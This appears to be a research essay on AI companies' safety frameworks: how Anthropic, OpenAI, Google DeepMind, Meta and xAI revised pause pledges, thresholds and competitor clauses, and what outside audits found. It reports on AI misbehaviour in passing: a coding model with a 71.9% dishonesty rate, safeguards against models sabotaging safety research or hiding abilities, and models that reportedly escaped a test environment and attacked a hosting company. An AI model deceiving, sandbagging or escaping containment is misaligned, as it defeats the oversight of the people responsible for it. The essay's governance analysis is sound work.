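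Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the policy did not require one, and the new Risk Reports cover some of what an affirmative case would have contained. It also kept its existing safeguards. Nearly all the promises it dropped in February 2026 were about more capable models it had not yet built.

### A competitor clause that works in the other direction

Under the second version, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. Under the third, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises to raise them in three circumstances set out in an appendix.

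In the first, Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that kind of argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay its own models until it does.

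The third applies when a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The two versions treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Under the old clause, Anthropic needed a reason to relax its strict safeguards, so they stayed in place if it could not tell what its rivals were doing. The new commitments require clear or strong evidence before any delay begins, so Anthropic can proceed under the same uncertainty. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies. The second scenario is especially hard to meet, since one competitor with poor safeguards is enough to rule it out.

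In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. By version 3.4, it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the three scenarios, a change it described as a clarification. A promise to consider something is very hard to break, so this wording probably does little to restore the old pledge.

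### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. The first report came out in February 2026 and the second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August, so the company has so far kept to its schedule.

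The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic stresses that these are not hard commitments, but it promises to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to reach it. The early record is good, though Anthropic both chose the goals and judged whether it had met them. By April the company had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects on security. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed a system for finding ways around its own biological weapons safeguards, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic had set that goal in February with "moderate confidence", so it was not trivially easy.

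Outside review was the weakest of the additions at first. Anthropic had to obtain it only if a report covered a highly capable model and the public version left out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Version 3.2, two months later, let the Trust request an external review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. The change strengthened outside review because someone other than the company's management can now start one.

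Version 3.0 also added sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on heavily to its list of risks, including the risk that a model could interfere with the training of its successors. It no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and it dropped references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. Anthropic did not explain these removals. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

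### Thresholds that moved after February 2026

Rewriting a threshold can change a commitment as much as deleting a promise, and it is often harder to tell whether the commitment has become stricter or looser. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3, from May 2026, only requires damage comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But it also requires that the model be able to stand in for one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists, which is more than giving significant help. As a result, some models could meet only the old definition and others only the new one.

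Anthropic worded its threshold for automated research three different ways in five months. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, a much higher bar. Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to accelerate progress further.

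The doubling means two years of progress in one, so if AI would normally improve by a factor of nine in a year, it would have to improve by a factor of 81. Under the July wording, the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress constant, though some people would have counted that case. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

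Even so, Anthropic soon decided that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company disclosed this in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on how current models behaved. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think that model had met the threshold, but it was uncertain.

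This decision was the first serious test of the changes in version 3.0. Under the older policy, a model that crossed this threshold would have needed stricter safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to pause without them. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to pursue its security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish Risk Reports. It has to delay only if one of the competitor scenarios applies. It is unclear whether the decision makes any particular model "highly capable", because the decision concerned Anthropic's general progress, while the rules on external review refer to models.

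### OpenAI's competitor clause and its missing categories

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The first version tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. It promised to deploy only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and to continue developing only those rated high or below. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

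The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework added a clause allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before relying on the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

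These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version, and the duty to announce an adjustment is valuable because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI was using the clause. But the third condition may be weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little to the overall risk. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether all four conditions were met, and would face no penalty for using the clause beyond the embarrassment of announcing it.

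OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in the same rewrite. It planned to address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The removal mattered because OpenAI had rated models such as GPT-4o and o1 as medium for persuasion, and a rating one level higher would have blocked their release under the old framework. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research categories, which carry lighter requirements. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own and began to study whether models might hide their abilities or undermine safeguards.

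The change to the testing of fine-tuned models attracted less notice. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, and it can be misused to bring out dangerous skills. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for specific kinds of misuse, without safeguards, to see the worst case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the 2025 framework no longer required this in general. On his reading, it required these tests only for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release, and OpenAI had left the change out of its own summary.

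### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's initial pause pledge was weaker than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it wrote that if the necessary safeguards were not ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The second option let it keep its word without pausing. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it added that some safeguards bring much less benefit if only one company applies them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This competitor clause had none of OpenAI's conditions and came a year before Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

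The same revision removed Google DeepMind's aim to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. The company now intended to test its most powerful models regularly, with no fixed interval. But the revision also added a section on deceptive models, and version 3.0, in September 2025, covered models that could resist human control. That version also added harmful manipulation as a risk category five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, so evidently the two companies were not simply copying each other's weaker commitments.

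Meta built its competitor clause into the definition of its thresholds rather than writing a separate exception. In its February 2025 framework, it promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta's would arguably no longer be unique, and the pledge would not apply.

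### How long individual promises lasted

The table gives lifetimes to the nearest month. For promises still in place, it counts up to mid-November 2026.

| Promise | Made | Changed | Months | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: loosen safeguards over another developer's conduct only in an extreme emergency | Sept 2023 | Oct 2024 | 13 | A competitor clause |
| Anthropic: reassess models after three months of improvements | Sept 2023 | Oct 2024 | 13 | Six months |
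| Anthropic: define tests for the next safety level in advance | Sept 2023 | March 2025 | 18 | A review of thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards |
| Anthropic: exclude only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders from ASL-3 security | Oct 2024 | May 2025 | 7 | Exclusion of all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| Anthropic: pause pledge | Sept 2023 | Feb 2026 | 29 | Delays that depend on competitors |
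| Anthropic: threshold at automating an entry-level researcher | Oct 2024 | Feb 2026 | 16 | Threshold at doubling the pace of AI progress |
| Anthropic: show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance | Feb 2026 | July 2026 | 4 | At least 200 employees |
| OpenAI: limits with no exception for competitors | Dec 2023 | April 2025 | 16 | A competitor clause with four conditions |
| OpenAI: track persuasion | Dec 2023 | April 2025 | 16 | Usage rules outside the framework |
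| OpenAI: test models fine-tuned for misuse | Dec 2023 | April 2025 | 16 | No general requirement |
| Google DeepMind: test at fixed intervals | May 2024 | Feb 2025 | 9 | Regular tests with no fixed interval |
| Anthropic: keep an officer responsible for the policy | Sept 2023 | Still in place | 38+ | |
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Feb 2026 | Still in place | 9+ | |

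The median lifetime of the eleven promises that changed is 16 months. Most of these promises are in the table because they changed, so this figure does not show how long a typical company promise lasts. Calculating a proper hazard rate would require a list of every promise in every version, including the many that nobody discusses because they are still there. The changes are also not independent. All three of OpenAI's came from a single rewrite, so they are closer to one event than to three.

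The pause pledge lasted 29 months, longer than the other ten, but this is weak evidence that it was durable because it was easy to keep during that time. Anthropic (2026) explained that it chose to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where it expected the requirements to be hardest to meet alone. Promises about staffing and reporting may last longer because appointing an officer or publishing a report is far easier than delaying a model.

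### Whether version 3.0 was a retreat

As worded, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework weakened the company's commitments to the public for when its models become more dangerous. People disagree about whether the old promise was worth much, and whether the new one is better because the company is more likely to keep it.

Gallagher treats the end of the pledge as confirmation that companies discard such promises when they become inconvenient. Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, started out fairly close to this position but came to see the document more favourably as they studied it. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old pledge would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while pausing to keep it would have credibly signalled that the danger was serious. They doubt that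 anyone will react as strongly if Anthropic concludes in a Risk Report that the risk is too high but justifies deployment anyway. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, and think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge, pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and later use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment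 the company will not follow.

This seems right, but Anthropic had other options. It could have kept a pause pledge for a narrower set of dangers. Williams and Freund themselves suggest promises that would not have depended on competitors, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Anthropic also supported its case by citing RAND's view that Security Level 5, the highest standard, is "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but a weaker one for turning Level 4 into a recommendation.

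People also disagree about how firm the old pledge was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Karnofsky grants that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund put more of the blame on Anthropic for giving that impression and not correcting it. If they are right, part of what the company lost in February 2026 was a reputation for firmness that its documents had never quite justified. People who relied on the pledge still had reason to feel misled.

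Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged candour because crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. There is some support for this, since Anthropic declared that it had reached the research threshold nine months after removing those consequences. But its models had also improved a great deal by then, so it might have had to make the same declaration under the old rules.

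Anthropic has also slowed down without a pledge requiring it to. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure model weights and improve alignment. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions count against the prediction that a company without a pause pledge will never hold anything back. But they are entirely at Anthropic's discretion, and nobody outside the company can object if the next delay is shorter or does not happen.

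On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and had begun working with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

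The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day waiting period is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach an extreme level, in which case the waits would add 12 weeks in total. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and hopes to formalize it and Anthropic's other voluntary measures over time.

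## What compliance audits found

A company can break a promise without changing its wording, so tracking revisions only partly measures how long a commitment lasted. Several outside groups have checked whether AI companies kept their promises. They relied mainly on information the companies chose to publish, so the groups' scores are limited evidence of what the companies did.

### The White House commitments after 17 months

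Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit. They scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text of the eight commitments. They used only information the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, so the companies controlled all the evidence. Two team members independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

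OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The body of the paper gives an average of 53.3%, while the abstracts of different versions give 52%, 53% and 54%.

According to the paper's abstract, companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The paper's company-by-company results give an average of 23% and ten companies at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in those results but is listed in the introduction as scoring zero.

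Companies that disclosed nothing also scored zero, so these low scores do not show that most companies left their weights unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to disclose anything, and companies have a good reason to say little about security, because describing their defences in detail could help an attacker. Some signatories also hardly develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

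Other scores are probably too generous. Companies averaged 92% for watermarking, partly because those that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

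The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but that explains at most about three of the 33 percentage points between the groups. The forum's members may take the commitments more seriously, or they may publish more. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, 69% against 45%, but the two groups signed too close together to test whether compliance declines as commitments age.

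An earlier assessment of the same commitments was more favorable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies for the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (July 2024) that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. The commitments are vague enough that both assessments could be right. For example, Stein-Perlman thought that even a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that excluded many problems with models arguably complied.

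### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to audit, because anyone can check whether a document exists and the promise had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. In March 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, including one from xAI that was only a draft. So at most eleven of the twenty signatories had published a finished framework on time.

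xAI then gave itself until 10 May to finish its framework and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. It published the full version on 20 August, six months after the Paris summit.

METR still counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. IBM and Samsung had published only partial documents, and the other six signatories had published nothing. Two of those six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

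The failure rate depends on the start date. Counting from May 2024, eight of twenty promises (40%) failed when they came due. None of the twelve published frameworks had disappeared by December 2025 if the count starts at publication, though several had changed a great deal. Treaty statistics usually start at entry into force, so they leave out states that signed a treaty but never ratified it. Including the eight companies that never published a full framework would therefore make company promises look worse than they should.

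The companies had also promised more than publishing a framework. The Midas Project (2025) graded the original sixteen signatories just after the deadline and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework, so the dispute in Meta's case was about the framework's content.

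*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the content of all twelve frameworks. A company that adopted the best practice of every other company would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The audit also found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether companies had kept them. A company with a vague framework can therefore score poorly without ever being found in breach of it.

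### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, which makes it one of the few audits that could show change over time. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected the evidence and sent it to seven outside experts: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. They graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

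| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies' grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same, but a small difference in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the report lists its grade as C in the table and C+ in the text. xAI's score was similarly close to a D-.

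The index also changed between editions. The institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and Trager joined the panel. xAI did not return the company survey, for the first time since the index began. A company could therefore have received a lower grade in summer without changing its behaviour. Thirty-five indicators stayed the same, so comparing those alone would be more informative than comparing overall grades.

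Most of the Future of Life Institute's index reflects its panel's view of what a responsible company should do, rather than whether companies kept their promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, received low grades even though they never signed the Seoul commitments. On the Seoul commitments, the institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's entry relies on its own answer to the survey, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what individual companies tell it.

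The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed that statement, though a single indicator cannot have moved the grades much. The institute does not grade the companies itself, but it chose the indicators, the evidence and the panel, so a more industry-friendly organisation would probably have produced higher grades. The panel's complaint that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pause pledges does not depend on the institute's views, because anyone can check it against the companies' frameworks.

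### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project has also recorded disputes over particular releases. Each dispute concerns a specific rule and a specific model, so it is better evidence than an overall score of whether a promise constrained a company.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the coding model as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI could not be certain that the model had reached that level, but applied its cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests.

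The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out another set of safeguards that its framework required at this level. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It added that its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and that its internal experts agreed.

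Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. Encode's founder, Revanur, sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that Steven Adler and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion as Calvin. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

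OpenAI treated the model as dangerous in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the danger, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because tests had not demonstrated that ability. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading.

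This case is best classified as a reinterpretation, because the text stayed the same and OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the document it published with the model. If the critics are right about the original meaning, it was also a breach. California's new law requires OpenAI to follow its framework, so a regulator or court could eventually decide whether it was. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

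The question came up again five months later, in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models it uses widely inside the company.

### Google and Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

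The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. After a follow-up question, Google said it had also run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a published summary of a model's tests and limits. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

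Google's first answer did not really address its promise, which concerns how much an update improves performance. This update nearly tripled a score on a reasoning test, whichever model it was built on. The test does not measure dangerous abilities, but the promise requires Google to evaluate improvements whether or not they are dangerous.

The second answer might be enough. Google had promised to evaluate the update, and the quoted wording does not require it to publish the results. If it finished the additional tests before launch, it kept the promise and was only late in publishing the results; otherwise it broke the promise. On the public evidence, Google reinterpreted when an update needs new tests, though a breach remains possible. The inference that Google used an unannounced model also calls for some caution, because the account comes from the group that made the allegation.

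### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1

The xAI case is much clearer because the company had promised to meet a numerical threshold. The framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August used MASK, which measures how often a model contradicts its own apparent beliefs, as the test for misalignment. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the rule for deployment, "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

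xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway. It explained that the model was for coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It also pointed out that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking.

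This was a breach, because the quoted rule covers deployment and makes no exception for coding models, and xAI did not claim one. The best defence is probably that the introduction to xAI's framework describes its thresholds as ones the company "may utilize", but that would make the rule almost meaningless. A later addition to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI never directly acknowledged the violation. Drew also concluded in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had violated its policy.

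The breach may have done little harm. AI Lab Watch thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with the kinds of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, so a model that failed it was not necessarily dangerous. Gallagher counters that a loss of control is arguably more likely with coding agents, which act on their own, than with a chatbot. For durability, it matters more that xAI exceeded its own limit within a week of setting it.

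### Promises that outsiders checked twice

Most audits check a promise only once, so a low score could mean that the company never kept the promise or that it kept it for a while and then stopped. Only the second case is decay, and telling the two apart requires at least two checks of the same promise. There are only a handful of these repeat checks.

| Promise | Earlier check | Later check | Pattern |
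|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework | 12 of 20, one a draft (March 2025) | 12 of 20 (December 2025) | Twelve kept it, some perhaps late; eight had not |
| OpenAI: reward reports of flaws in its AI systems | Excluded problems with models (July 2024) | Full marks (December 2024) | Improvement, or a more lenient check |
| Microsoft and Meta: test for self-replication | No sign of such tests (July 2024) | No credit for covering all the listed risks (December 2024) | No sign that either ever kept it |
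| xAI: publish reports on models' abilities and risks | None with Grok 4 at launch (July 2025) | Model cards (August 2025) | Kept late |
| xAI: keep dishonesty below 50% | 71.9% (August 2025) | 49% for a later model | Broken, then narrowly kept |
| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment | In dispute (February 2026) | In dispute (July 2026) | Unresolved |
| Anthropic: publish system prompts and log changes | Began in August 2024 | Still doing so (June 2026) | Kept |
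| xAI: keep its published system prompts up to date | Began in May 2025 | Last update in December 2025 (checked June 2026) | Possibly lapsed |

The comparisons are rough because different people made the two checks, often by different standards. Meta, for example, told Transformer that it did not test specifically for self-replication but did test for autonomous hacking, which it considered related. Wang and colleagues gave credit only to companies that tested for every risk on the White House list, so Meta could have started testing for self-replication and still scored zero.

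xAI improved its safety reporting under criticism. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Grok 4 without a public safety report, although its Seoul commitments included transparency. By late August, xAI had published model cards for Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1. The second card allowed outsiders to catch the MASK breach, so xAI's improved reporting exposed its failure to keep another promise.

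Of the promises in the table, only xAI's, in the last row, looks like one that was kept and then dropped. System prompts are the standing instructions a company gives its model. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change led the chatbot to make racially charged statements, and said it would update them regularly. The Future of Life Institute recorded no update after December 2025. xAI may have stopped publishing changes, or it may have made none since. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps for almost two years, but without the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

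The other failures mostly happened when a company first had to act on its promise. Eight Seoul signatories produced no full framework by the deadline, xAI set a limit and within days released a model that exceeded it, and OpenAI narrowed its safeguard rule with the first model that reached the relevant level. Anthropic had similarly narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before first having to meet it. If this pattern is general, a constant yearly hazard rate describes company promises poorly. A promise could last for years while no model came near its threshold and then fail at the first test, so its age would be weak evidence of its strength.

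There are too few cases to be confident about this. Watchdogs also look hardest at new rules and major launches, and they publish the cases where they suspect a violation. Nobody has counted the releases where a company reached a threshold and applied the promised safeguards. OpenAI says it did so for biology with GPT-5.3-Codex, in the same launch that caused the dispute over misalignment. Without that count, nobody can calculate a breach rate from the three disputed releases.

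## Which pressures moved the companies, and when promises held

AI companies have often weakened a promise around the time it first became expensive to keep. That timing is by itself only weak evidence of commercial pressure, because a company might also discover that a rule is badly written only when it has to apply it. The decision-makers' own statements are somewhat better evidence, especially if they are embarrassing to the people who made them. Comparing two decisions that differ in one important respect is better still, and a few such comparisons are possible.

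### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause pledge

Anthropic blamed a combination of ambiguous thresholds, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements that would be very hard for one company to meet alone.

The thresholds were ambiguous because tests could not show whether a model had crossed them. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

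Anthropic needed that case because it had never expected to meet the highest requirements alone. In 2023 it hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would then help coordinate safeguards. Federal policy instead moved towards competitiveness and economic growth. On this account, politics mattered mainly because governments did not provide that help. Anthropic does not claim that any official asked it to drop the pledge.

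Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on rivals. He told TIME in February 2026 that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. He also denied that the company had given in to market incentives. These remarks are hard to reconcile fully, since falling behind competitors is how a company usually feels market pressure. Anthropic says it worries about falling behind because it would lose its ability to do safety research. That explanation may be sincere, but a company that mainly cared about revenue could also give it.

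Anthropic's decision to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 helps separate these reasons. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution while it was still unsure whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Its rivals were no more bound then than they were nine months later, and federal politics had already turned. The clearest difference is how much of a burden the safeguards were. Anthropic describes the ASL-3 safeguards as achievable "at reasonable costs" to its operations and doubts that those at higher levels would be.

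This comparison is fairly good evidence that expected difficulty had more influence than ambiguity on whether Anthropic kept its promises. It cannot show what kind of difficulty mattered. Some of the higher requirements may have been technically impossible for any company, while others may only have been slow and expensive to meet.

Williams and Freund point out that if unbound rivals were the core problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for rules to bind them. Karnofsky had already addressed this argument, saying that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Anthropic has since done more to push for rules. Amodei published detailed legislative proposals on 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

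### The pressure to find a model safe

Karnofsky also describes pressure under the old policy to avoid a pause by declaring that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Ambiguous tests make this problem worse, because an evaluator can honestly reach the convenient conclusion.

Karnofsky's account deserves some weight because he concedes that Anthropic's judgements about its own models were open to distortion. But he led the rewrite that his account supports, so it is moderate evidence at best. An example of a finding that changed under pressure would be much stronger evidence.

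If Karnofsky is right, a very strict promise can fail before anyone changes its wording. Evaluators conclude that the model is below the threshold, so the company never has to pause and the promise looks intact to outsiders. A weaker promise might produce more honest findings, but those findings would require less of the company. Williams and Freund were less worried about losing the pause pledge than they might have been, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

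### OpenAI's preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before an initial public offering, according to a summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

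OpenAI denied the next day that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both accounts describe senior staff in charge of separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether one team still looks at all the risks.

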